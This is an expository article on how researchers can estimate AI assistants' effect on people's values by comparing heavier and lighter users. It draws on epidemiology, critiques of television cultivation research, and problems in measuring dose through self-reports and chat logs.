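# Measuring AI's influence on human values by comparing degrees of exposure

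## Why researchers compare degrees of AI exposure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary language. To find out whether these assistants change what people value, researchers would normally compare users with people the technology has not reached. That comparison is hard to make because almost everyone now encounters AI output in some form. Researchers instead compare people who have more contact with AI to people who have less, and infer AI's effect from how their values differ.

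Suppose a national survey has asked people the same questions every year since 2022 to measure how much they value personal independence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average has risen from 50 to 54 by 2026. AI assistants spread during those years, but prices also rose, governments changed, and other events might have affected people's values. To attribute any of the four-point rise to AI, a researcher needs to know what the 2026 average would have been without it. In a drug trial, patients on placebo provide this kind of comparison, but there is no obvious comparison group for AI.

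The changes at issue are slow. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define longitudinal effects as those that grow with the length of use or appear only after it, including shifts in users' opinions, beliefs and goals. They recommend treating a language model as an intervention on people and measuring the people with established instruments, including questionnaires on basic values. Measuring the effect of an intervention also requires a comparison.

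### How much AI people use

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the most detailed recent count for the United States, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Of these, 49% said they use AI chatbots and 51% said they do not. About a quarter of all adults use one every day: 8% about once, 12% more than once, and 4% almost constantly. Another 10% use one several days a week, and 15% less often. In August 2024, 33% had ever used a chatbot, though Pew worded the question differently then.

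The half of the population that doesn't use chatbots is a poor comparison group. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read those summaries without using a chatbot. Even people who do neither may read texts or talk to people influenced by an assistant. Non-users are also older on the whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly three quarters of adults aged 65 and over never use chatbots.

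Later surveys give higher totals. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the week before a May 2026 poll, up from 52% in early 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, only 21% said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. Some of this spread must come from differences in the questions, since a person who never opens a chatbot may well have "interacted with AI".

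The surveys also disagree about the direction of the trend, and neither trend is settled. Annenberg's share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% in its February–March wave to 16% in the summer, a larger drop than sampling error would easily explain. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) covers a further wave in October, which used new wording and a scale that stops at "5 or more days", and cautions that such changes may affect what people report.

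The level of heavy use is more certain than the trend. Pew's three daily categories add up to 24% of adults in February, Annenberg's summer figure is 16%, and Epoch's August figure is 19%. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only use at work, reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026. So between about a sixth and a quarter of American adults use AI on most days, while one large group uses it occasionally and another says they don't use it.

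Most of this contact has little obvious connection to values. Searching for information is the most common purpose in the February survey (42% of adults), while 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of adults in an October survey were using chatbots for election information, and 40% of those, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. If assistants influence people's values, they may do so mostly while people are asking about something else.

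### Terms and notation

*Value drift* is a gradual change in what a person or population considers good, right or important. The term does not imply that the change is bad. *Exposure* is any contact with AI output, whether direct (using an assistant) or indirect (through texts and people that an assistant has influenced). The *dose* is the number a study uses to measure exposure, such as hours a week, messages sent or months since a person began using an assistant.

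Statisticians write Y(d) for the score a person would have at dose d, and call these scores potential outcomes. If the dose is weekly hours of use and Y is the independence score from the survey above, then Y(10) is a person's score in a world where they use an assistant for ten hours a week, and Y(0) is the same person's score in a world without any exposure. The effect of ten hours a week on this person is Y(10) − Y(0).

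Researchers can't observe both outcomes in that difference for the same person, since each person has only one dose at a time, so they use averages. Let m(d) be the average of Y(d) over the whole population. Plotted against d, m(d) is the *dose-response curve*, which shows the average outcome that each dose would cause. In an experiment with an unexposed group, that group's average score is an estimate of m(0), so it matters much less that no single person shows both outcomes. If everyone has some exposure, there is no such group, and researchers can't observe Y(0) for anyone or its average, m(0).

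Researchers see the *observed gradient*, which is the difference in outcomes between people at different doses, whatever its cause. For example, in the summer survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 9% of non-users, 14% of light users and 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next ten years. (This is an opinion about AI rather than a value, but the logic is the same.) Using AI may make people hopeful about it, hopeful people may choose to use it more, or a third factor, such as a job in the technology industry, may produce both the use and the hope. The last case is *confounding*, a distortion that arises when something else affects both the dose and the outcome. Confounding can give the observed gradient quite a different shape from the dose-response curve, and only the curve describes AI's effect.

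### Rose's argument about uniform exposure

Epidemiologists faced the problem of having no unexposed group long before AI. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Geoffrey Rose (1985) asked what would happen if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Some people would get lung cancer and others would not. Researchers could compare patients with healthy people, or follow a large group for decades to see who fell ill, but neither method would reveal the effect of smoking, because everyone would have smoked the same amount. They would find only differences in susceptibility, many of them inherited, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

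Rose granted that in one sense they would be right, because when everyone smokes, genes do help determine who gets cancer. The studies would explain why one person fell ill and another did not, but they would not explain why lung cancer is so common in the whole population. Cigarettes are the cause of that. Rose distinguished between the causes of cases and the causes of incidence (the rate of new cases), and observed that the more widespread a cause is, the less it explains which individuals are affected.

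His real example was drinking water. All of Scotland has soft water, and within Scotland the softness of a town's water is not visibly related to its death rate from heart disease. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies far more, the two are strongly correlated, with a magnitude of 0.67. A study confined to Scotland would have missed this correlation however many patients it enrolled.

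Suppose every adult in a country uses the same AI assistant for an hour a day, and values there have drifted. A researcher who asks which adults drifted furthest may find that they are younger, lonelier, or less sure of their opinions to begin with. Those findings could be true and useful, but the researcher could still conclude that the drift is a matter of personality, because the assistant would not show up as a cause when everyone used it equally.

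In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reduces this part of the argument to the range of exposure. If everyone has smoked the same number of pack-years (packs a day multiplied by years of smoking), the solution is to find another population that smokes less. Marmot adds that researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons because, in a country with more smokers and more lung cancer, the non-smokers might be the ones getting the cancer. They would rather compare people with different smoking histories within one population.

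### What variation in dose adds

Lung cancer researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers. Rose noted that the populations they studied happened to contain about equal numbers of each, so ordinary methods worked. AI use in 2026 falls between that case and a country where everyone smokes the same amount. A group with no exposure is hard to find, but the amount of use varies enormously, from someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a year to someone who talks to one all day. If each additional hour of use changes people's values, heavier users' values should on average have changed more, and researchers can detect that difference, confounding aside.

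Comparing degrees of exposure reveals only the part of AI's effect that differs between doses. In each of four invented histories, the average score starts at 50 in 2022. The table gives the average score in 2026 at several weekly doses.

| What happened after 2022 | 0 hours (nobody) | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI did nothing; other causes added 4 points for everyone | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
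| B. Any use of AI added 4 points | 50 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| C. Each weekly hour added 0.4 points | 50 | 50.4 | 52 | 54 |
| D. Any use added 4 points, and each weekly hour another 0.4 | 50 | 54.4 | 56 | 58 |

The zero-hours column has no people in it, so a researcher can use only the other three. A and B are identical in those columns, although AI is responsible for nothing in A and for everything in B. In both C and D, scores differ by 3.6 points between one hour and ten. Scores in D are four points higher throughout, but any outside cause that raised everyone's score by four points would make C's scores match D's.

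The algebra is short. Suppose that for every dose above zero

m(d) = m(0) + c + b·d,

where c is the part of AI's effect that is the same at all doses and b is the part that each extra hour adds. Subtract the average at a low dose d₁ from the average at a high dose d₂, and the result is b·(d₂ − d₁). Both m(0) and c have cancelled. However large c is, and however many people the study includes, comparing doses above zero will not reveal it.

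A weak gradient is therefore poor evidence that AI has had little effect. Weak relationships also call for caution because a factor that predicts individual outcomes poorly can still account for most cases in a population. In a study of British civil servants, a population with both smokers and non-smokers, Marmot and colleagues calculated that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Smoking is a poor predictor of who will die of lung cancer because most smokers do not die of it. Hours of AI use could likewise be a bad predictor of any one person's values and still account for much of a population's drift.

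### Three sources of variation and two questions

Researchers can compare people on three kinds of difference. The most obvious is intensity of use, measured in hours, days or messages. Another is which assistant they use. In the Pew Research Center's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Two people can spend equal time with different assistants and get different advice. But comparing assistants also misses any influence they share. If every assistant nudges its users toward compromise, for example, the comparison will not show it.

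The remaining source of variation is when people started using AI. The share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT was 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they use it, though the question's wording changed over this period. Today's users therefore include people with three years of exposure and people with a few months.

With any of these, researchers may ask one of two easily confused questions. The first is whether more use changes values more. This is a question about the *slope effect*, the effect of a small increase in dose on people already at a given dose. A parent deciding whether to cut a teenager's chatbot time from two hours a day to one wants to know this. The second question is how much AI has changed values in total, which depends on the *level effect*, the effect of a given dose compared with no exposure. The survey researcher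 with the unexplained four points was asking about the level effect.

Either the slope or the level effect can be zero when the other is not. In history B, the slope among users is zero and the level effect is four points. If assistants instead affected only people who used them more than twenty hours a week, the slope could be steep near that threshold while the level effect for a typical user was zero. Researchers may be able to estimate the slope by comparing people at different doses, provided they can deal with confounding. The level effect is m(d) − m(0), so where nobody has a dose of zero, researchers need an assumption to estimate m(0).

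## What television research found by comparing heavy and light viewers

Researchers faced the same problem with television. In the 1970s George Gerbner and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to know how television affects people's picture of the world, but almost every American watched it. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Trends in network television drama*, wrote that they could not find non-viewers who resembled viewers in all important respects, and that experiments were too unlike everyday viewing to replace such a control group. So they compared heavy viewers with light viewers. They called the method *cultivation analysis* because they thought television shaped people's outlook over years of viewing.

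Most of this research measured beliefs about crime, trust in other people, and opinions about politics and the roles of women. Potter's 1994 critique of the field's methods, *Cultivation Theory and Research*, found very little work on values. Cultivation research is therefore useful here mainly as a long trial of the method of comparing degrees of exposure.

### How the comparison worked

The group began by analyzing what television showed. Every year, trained coders went through a sample of network drama and recorded who committed violence, who suffered it, and how different kinds of characters fared. From 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters in prime-time drama were involved in violence. The official rate in the United States was 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people.

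The group then wrote survey questions that had different answers on television and in real life. One asked people whether their chance of being involved in violence in any given week was about one in ten or about one in a hundred. "One in ten" was the *television answer*, the one closer to the world shown on screen. Neither option was accurate, as Potter points out, because the group's own figures implied a chance of 30% to 64% on television and about a third of 1% in real life.

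The researchers sorted people by the daily hours of television they reported watching. In several national surveys, light viewers watched less than two hours a day and heavy viewers more than four. The *cultivation differential* is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. It is an observational measure of how answers differ between two ranges of exposure.

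In a 1979 national survey, 84% of low-income people chose "one in ten" whether they watched a little or a lot, so their differential was zero. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers chose it, while heavy viewers were almost as likely to choose it as the low-income group. (The 1980 report words this item in two ways, once about the respondent's own chances and once about how many Americans out of 100 are involved in violence. People could reasonably answer those differently.)

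### Hirsch's reanalysis

Heavy viewers differed from light viewers in many ways besides their viewing. They tended to have less money and education, and people with less of either were more mistrustful to begin with. Gerbner's team knew this and repeated their comparisons among people who shared a trait, such as having been to college. In the early work, they usually controlled for one trait at a time.

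Controlling for one trait at a time can leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose that television has no effect on fear, and that 20% of people with high income and high education are fearful. Low income adds 20 percentage points, and so does low education. Suppose also that the four combinations of income and education are equally common, and that heavy viewers make up 20% of the people with neither disadvantage, 50% of those with one, and 80% of those with both. The differentials are then:

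| Comparison of heavy and light viewers | Differential |
|---|---|
| No controls | 12 points |
| Within each education level | about 7 points |
| Within each income level | about 7 points |
| Within each combination of income and education | 0 points |

Income and education together explain the whole gap, but a researcher who controlled for each separately would still find a gap each time and might conclude that neither explained it.

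In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's group had used, and Michael Hughes published a similar reanalysis the same year. According to *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014), the cultivation effects disappeared in both once demographic controls were added. Hirsch and Hughes concluded that the original gaps reflected what kinds of people watched a lot of television.

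The same pattern appears in the 1980 report from Gerbner's own group. Among people with a high-school education, the group found a correlation of 0.06 between viewing and agreement with statements of alienation, such as that the lot of the average person is getting worse. Controlling for any one of eight variables, including age, sex, race and income, left the correlation at 0.03 or higher, but controlling for all eight at once reduced it to 0.01.

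Hirsch also found that non-viewers tended to be more fearful and alienated than light viewers, and that extreme viewers, who watched eight or more hours a day, were less so than ordinary heavy viewers. If television makes people fearful, we would expect the opposite in both cases. The result for non-viewers is weaker evidence, because people who avoid something nearly everyone uses are likely to be unusual in other ways. But extreme viewers had the most exposure, so a theory that television's effects accumulate has to account for their result.

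Comparing broad bands hides both reversals, because "under two hours" includes the non-viewers and "over four hours" includes the extreme viewers. Hirsch complained that the bands also changed from sample to sample. In one article, Gerbner's group started the heavy band at six hours. The group replied in 1981 that "light" and "heavy" had always been relative terms. Potter thinks this reply missed the point, because moving the boundaries can change the result when the relationship is not a straight line. Potter recommends that researchers report results for several sets of boundaries or plot the whole curve, which seems right and takes very little extra work.

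### Mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner's group accepted that the overall association between viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when several factors were controlled for at once. They replied that an average near zero could hide real associations within particular groups. Among people with some college education, the correlation was 0.14 and stayed there with all the controls applied. The argument is fair in principle, but the evidence for it is weak. The college result rests on about 240 people and is only just statistically significant, and the other two education groups showed no such association. Researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some correlations of that size by chance.

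The group explained this pattern by *mainstreaming*, the idea that heavy viewing draws different groups toward a common outlook. On this account, viewing is associated with alienation among college-educated people because their outlook starts out less alienated than the one television presents, and others show no association because their outlook is already close to it.

In a chapter for *Media Effects*, edited by Bryant and Zillmann (2002), Gerbner's group reported later data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The results covered the Mean World Index, which is three questions about whether other people are selfish or untrustworthy, and how people describe their politics. Heavy viewers were expected to be more likely to call themselves "moderate", because programmes made for a mass audience avoid taking sides.

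| Group and answer | Light viewers | Heavy viewers | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college, high mistrust | 53% | 53% | 0 |
| Some college, high mistrust | 28% | 43% | +15 |
| Democrats, "moderate" | 34% | 40% | +6 |
| Republicans, "moderate" | 21% | 36% | +15 |

The two education groups are 25 points apart among light viewers and 10 points apart among heavy viewers. The two parties are 13 points apart among light viewers and 4 points apart among heavy viewers. Television may have caused the smaller gaps among heavy viewers, but so may selection. A college-educated person who watched four or more hours a day may have been ill, out of work or short of money, and therefore had more in common with people who had not been to college. According to *Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017), Hughes raised a general version of this objection, arguing that some third variable could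 explain the link between viewing and mainstream views.

Mainstreaming also changed what counted as evidence, because according to the 1980 report either a positive or a negative correlation can support the theory, depending on where a group starts. For example, non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents on average, but non-white respondents who watched more television were slightly less mistrustful than those who watched less (a correlation of −0.10). The researchers interpreted this as television bringing non-white viewers' mistrust down toward the mainstream level.

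The same report also introduced *resonance*, the idea that television affects people most when their lives match what it shows. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald had found in Toronto that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they took account of neighbourhood crime, and concluded that the association between viewing and fear was spurious. Gerbner's group pointed out that the association was strongest in high-crime areas, and argued that people there received a "double dose" of the message.

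Mainstreaming and resonance are each plausible, but together they can explain nearly every result. If a group that is already fearful shows no association with viewing, it can be described as already in the mainstream; if it shows a strong association, television can be said to resonate with its experience. Both results appear in the 1979 survey. Low-income people showed no association on the question about the chances of violence, which the report explains by mainstreaming. Low-income city dwellers showed the strongest association on an index of five questions about crime (0.26, or 0.13 with controls), which the report explains by resonance. Hirsch titled a 1981 rejoinder *Distinguishing Good Speculation from Bad Theory*.

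The theory became harder to refute because researchers chose between mainstreaming and resonance after seeing the results, but mainstreaming on its own is testable. It predicts that groups will be closer together among heavy viewers than among light ones, and that they will meet near a position researchers can work out from the content beforehand. The prediction would be wrong if the groups were further apart among heavy viewers, or met somewhere else.

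### The average association and its cause

Researchers repeatedly found the same small association in these comparisons. In *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, Morgan and Shanahan pooled the findings of many studies in a meta-analysis and got an average correlation of 0.09. A later meta-analysis of 406 independent samples gave 0.107, with little change over the decades.

A correlation of 0.10 means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. If half the population gives the television answer, this correlation corresponds to 55% of the heavier-viewing half giving it and 45% of the lighter-viewing half. In the chapter for Bryant and Zillmann, Gerbner's group argued that margins like this decide elections. They also expected the gap to be small, because light viewers may watch several hours a day and live among heavy viewers. Any effect that light and heavy viewers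 share does cancel out of the comparison, but the group could have made the same argument if there were no shared effect.

A small correlation can also easily arise when viewing has no effect. If a single trait explains the whole association, the correlation between viewing and the answer is the product of the trait's correlations with each of them, so two correlations of 0.32 are enough to give 0.10. Education's correlations with answers in the 1980 report were close to that size: −0.28 with the Mean World Index and −0.31 with alienation. Most studies control for education, but a trait nobody measured could also produce a small correlation.

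Pooling hundreds of studies does not solve this. It removes most of the random error, so there is little doubt that heavy viewers answer somewhat differently, but if the studies all fail to account for the same trait, averaging them does not correct the error. Jamieson and Romer note that nearly all the research in the earlier meta-analysis surveyed people only once, which leaves the cause open. Fearful people might stay at home and watch more television. Cultivation theorists responded, as McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* recounts, by asking where the fear came from. The Toronto study suggests that one source is neighbourhood crime.

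Jamieson and Romer compared years instead of viewers. They coded violence in popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010 and tested whether fear of crime was unusually high in years when television was unusually violent. The mix of viewers changes little from one year to the next, so differences between heavy and light viewers should not distort the result. Fear was higher in years when television was more violent, even with the real crime rate held constant. But television violence did not predict whether people thought crime was rising in their area, the belief that produces the fear according to cultivation theory. The analysis had only 25 yearly data points, so it is modest support for an effect of television and some evidence against the theory's explanation of that effect.

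### What carries over to AI assistants

Gerbner's group used total hours of viewing as the dose because they believed that most programmes carried the same underlying messages. That assumption was reasonable when three networks dominated American television, but it became less so from the 1980s, when cable gave viewers a large choice of narrowly targeted programming, as *Cable and the role of program distribution in media cultivation* describes.

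The assumption failed in studies from the Netherlands and Australia, where total viewing hours would have been a poor measure of exposure to violent drama. In the Netherlands, heavy and light viewers watched about the same amount of fictional entertainment, and heavy viewers spent their additional hours on informational programmes. The association between viewing and beliefs about violence was weak there. In Australia, students who watched more American programmes were more likely to see their own country as dangerous, but the amount of Australian television they watched made no difference.

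Users of AI assistants probably share even less content than cable viewers did, and cable viewers already shared less than audiences in the three-network era. One person may spend ten hours a week having an assistant fix code, while another spends ten hours asking it about a failing marriage. Measured in hours, they are equally exposed, though they have read almost nothing in common. Social media is probably a closer comparison than television. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 66 samples and found an average correlation of 0.123 between social media use and people's attitudes and beliefs. The association was stronger in studies of exposure to specific kinds of content than in studies of general use, and weaker where researchers measured active use. For television, total viewing had a stronger association than viewing of specific kinds of content.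 If assistants follow the social media pattern, a study that counts only hours will tend to understate the association between particular kinds of conversation and people's values.

Assistants may still have something like a mainstream, because millions of people use the same model and its answers to many questions may lean the same way however people phrase them. Researchers would have to establish this by coding the answers, as Gerbner's coders did with television drama, before they could predict which answer heavy users would move toward.

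An assistant that tends to agree with its users could also have the opposite effect from mainstreaming. Heavy use might make liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative. If the two shifts cancelled out, heavy and light users would have the same average score even though many heavy users had changed. Researchers therefore also need to compare how spread out people's values are at each level of use, and to predict before looking at the data whether heavy users will be closer together or further apart.

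## Defining and measuring the dose of AI exposure

To compare heavy and light users of AI, researchers must first define heavy use. Gerbner's group counted hours of television, and hours are the obvious choice for AI too. Researchers could also count messages, words read, or only the conversations that touch on values. The same people can rank in opposite orders depending on the measure.

### What to count

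One hypothetical user, a programmer, spends ten hours a week having an AI assistant write and fix code, while another spends one hour a week asking it about moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much to do for an ageing parent.

| Weekly dose | Programmer | Advice-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10 | 1 |
| Messages sent | 200 | 20 |
| Words read | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of conversations touching on values | 1% | 100% |
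| Hours of conversation touching on values | 0.1 | 1 |

The programmer's dose is ten times the advice-seeker's on the first three measures and a tenth of it on the last. If moral advice changes people's values and coding help does not, a study that measures dose in hours will classify the advice-seeker, whose values are changing, as a light user, and could find that heavy users' values changed less.

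The right measure depends on how AI is supposed to affect values. If people absorb an assistant's outlook by reading a lot of its prose, words read is a sensible dose. If they are persuaded by its advice, hours of conversation about values would be better. And if assistants matter mainly because they replace time with other people, then total hours are what count, coding included. (The share of conversations touching on values is a poor dose on its own, because someone who asks one moral question a year and nothing else scores 100%.)

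General use and advice-seeking differ in practice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 43% of its 121 participants used a chatbot for any purpose several times a day, but only 8% asked for advice on personal decisions that often, and 12% never asked for it. A question about general use therefore puts 43% of participants in the top category, while a question about advice spreads them across the whole scale.

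The choice of dose measure can also reverse a result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. The outcome was well-being rather than values. In the same statistical model, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), while people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48). Someone could therefore cite the study as evidence that chatbot users are happier or that they are less happy, depending on which measure they chose.

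Zhang and colleagues adapted their intensity measure from a questionnaire about Facebook, and people score higher on it if they feel proud of using chatbots. It therefore partly measures how much people like the product, which could depend on how well their lives are going. The positive association with intensity disappeared in a model that used the chat histories of the 237 participants who shared them.

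Measuring how much use touches on values is harder than counting hours. Surveys can ask people what they use AI for, but asking only about their main purpose misses a lot. Only 11.8% of the Character.AI users chose companionship, while 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot freely. Asking about every purpose overstates some uses, because people will tick things they rarely do. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 80.3% of students who used AI said they used it to explain concepts. In an analysis of conversation logs, a similar category made up 33.5% of conversations. The study attributes the gap mostly to the difference between counting students and counting conversations.

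The other option is to classify the conversations. The usual categories are too broad for this purpose. In United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages count as "asking", which covers both a request for a train time and a question about whether to leave a marriage. Finer categories require judging every conversation, a task researchers usually leave to a language model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the topics of real conversations, and the model's labels matched those of human annotators 70% of the time. Labelling also doesn't show how much influence the excluded conversations have. Giving the programmer's coding hours a weight of zero assumes they have none, but an assistant may express attitudes while it helps with something else.

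### Adding up use over time

Values presumably change over months or years, so a single week's use may be the wrong dose. A more general measure adds up all of a person's past use and gives older use less weight:

D(T) = Σ h(t) · v(t) · r^(T − t), summed over every week t from 1 to T

Here T is the week of the survey and D(T) is the cumulative dose by then. In week t, h(t) is the hours of use and v(t) is the share of those hours that touches on values, so h(t)v(t) is the hours of value-related use. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a week's influence that remains one week later, so r^(T − t) is the fraction of week t's influence that remains at the time of the survey.

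The dose is the total of all past use when r = 1, because nothing fades, and only the current week's use when r = 0. Values in between are easier to interpret as a half-life, the number of weeks after which half the influence has gone. For a half-life of H weeks, r = 0.5^(1/H), or about 0.93 for ten weeks.

The half-life used to discount past exposure can affect who counts as heavily exposed. Suppose a former user talked to an AI assistant about personal matters for five hours a week for 100 weeks and stopped 50 weeks ago, while a new user has done the same for the past ten weeks. The new user has the higher dose only if the half-life is short.

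| Dose | Former user | New user |
|---|---|---|
| Hours this week | 0 | 5 |
| Plain total | 500 | 50 |
| Half-life of 10 weeks | 2 | 37 |
| Half-life of 100 weeks | 256 | 48 |

Whether dose means current use or also includes past use affects how researchers treat people who quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. By the second survey, 108 of them no longer used chatbots, and the study coded their intensity of use as zero. That is accurate for current use, but if a chatbot's influence lasts, these people still have a substantial dose and differ from people who never used one.

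Researchers have little basis for choosing r because there is little direct evidence on how long an assistant's influence on values lasts. They could try several half-lives and report all the results. Choosing the one that gives the strongest association would repeat the problem with Gerbner's shifting bands. The formula also assumes that the hundredth hour of use adds as much as the first and that influence fades at a steady rate. No one has established either assumption for values. Months since adoption is a simpler measure, but it gives the same dose to daily and occasional users who started at the same time.

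The exposure in an hour of use also changes as the product changes. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the model behind ChatGPT since 2022 but kept the name. Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, 825,000 exchanges in all. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the share of the assistant's messages in which it presented itself in human-like ways rose from about 30% to about 60%. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of its suggestions for continuing the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the whole period studied.

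People's use changed too. Conversations with GPT-4o were about programming 52% less often than conversations with the earlier GPT-3.5, and about health 33% more often. Two people who each used ChatGPT for 200 hours, one in 2023 and the other in 2025, therefore had rather different exposures. The histories record which model produced each reply, so researchers can compute a separate cumulative dose for each model. A survey can't easily do this, since most people don't know which model they were using in a given month.

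### How accurately people report their use

Most studies rely on people's own estimates of their use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons between self-reported digital media use and logs of the same people's use, and found an average correlation of 0.38. The comparisons were mostly about phones and social media, and none were about AI assistants.

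Average self-reports were no more accurate. In 49 comparisons of mean reported use with mean logged use, only three reported means were within 5% of the logged mean. Of the other 46, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. Parry and colleagues note that people find it hard to recall activities that are frequent, brief and mixed in with other things. Asking a chatbot a dozen quick questions during a working day seems to fit that description.

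The closest test for AI comes from Emily McKinley and colleagues, who collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 university students and 455 members of the general public. Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, reports that AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. The public sample also said how often they used AI, and Dolan describes the correlation between their answers and the logs as moderate, the word Parry and colleagues use for a correlation of 0.38. The logs covered only the Chrome browser and left out mobile apps, which may explain some of the disagreement. The percentage of visits is also an odd measure of dose, because an hour-long conversation can take place on one page.

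*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), found better agreement, though in a weaker test. It compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories and found similar session lengths and similar activity on a typical day. But Voncken did not link answers to histories, so the thesis compares only the two groups as a whole, which can look alike even if every individual misjudges their own use.

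The same thesis suggests that people remember long, deliberate sessions but forget quick questions. Survey respondents were 54 percentage points more likely to show paragraph-length prompts as their typical style, while one-line prompts were far more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four types of task, compared with two in the survey.

People can recall whether they used AI more easily than how much they used it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed a random group of students to use AI for a learning task. This raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points as measured by activity in the provided ChatGPT accounts, and by 60.9 points as reported by the students. The gap is small, but the students were answering a yes-or-no question about one task, while a study of values needs an estimate of how much people used AI over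 months.

Some surveys measure habit or dependence instead of hours of use. These scales are even less suitable as measures of dose, because a person can feel dependent on a chatbot they use for ten minutes a day. *Quantifying digital habits* (2025) compared a standard habit questionnaire with six weeks of tracked app use among 6,816 people and found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.32. For scales of problematic use, the average correlation in Parry and colleagues' review was 0.25.

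### Logs and donated chat histories

Automatic records of AI use don't rely on people's memory. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, used data from a parental monitoring app that families had installed on the devices of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17. About a third of the children used AI apps. Among those who did, mean use was 2.37 minutes a day and median use was 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds). The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day.

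With a distribution this skewed, a few people can determine the result. The standard deviation was 10.55 minutes, which implies that the heaviest user alone accounts for about an eighth of the variation in minutes among 2,072 users. A straight line fitted to minutes of use would depend heavily on whether that child's values had changed. Researchers often use the logarithm of the dose to reduce this influence, but the slope then describes the effect of a proportional increase, such as a doubling, instead of an extra minute.

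These totals are probably too low. The monitoring app missed AI use in web browsers and by voice, and it relied mainly on keystrokes, so it may not have counted time spent reading replies. Browser logs, by contrast, miss AI use in other apps. Pew Research Center (2025), which tracked web browsing to study how people encounter AI online, warns that its data also left out pages behind a login and unregistered devices, such as work computers.

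The most detailed records are *donated chat histories*. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations, and in Europe data protection law gives them a right to do so. Some share the file with researchers, usually for payment. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, going back to the creation of their accounts. Researchers can use such a file to calculate the cumulative dose week by week, including the share of conversations that touch on values.

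Researchers who use chat histories to measure exposure in hours need a rule for converting messages into time. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the average conversation lasted 16.6 hours but contained only six exchanges, because people leave a conversation open and return to it days later. Researchers therefore have to decide how long a gap can be before it stops counting as use. Counting messages or words avoids this decision.

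People who donate their chat histories are an unusual group. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) drew on an earlier study that had recruited people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Of 2,884 people who met the earlier study's requirements, including weekly use of ChatGPT, 767 donated their histories. When the researchers later asked them for their records of past Prolific studies, 425 of the 767 shared them.

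The people who shared this second record used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not, with a median of 1.18 messages a day in both groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison includes only people who had already agreed once to share their private conversations. The 2,117 eligible people who never agreed may have more to hide, or may care more about privacy, which is itself a value that a study might want to measure.

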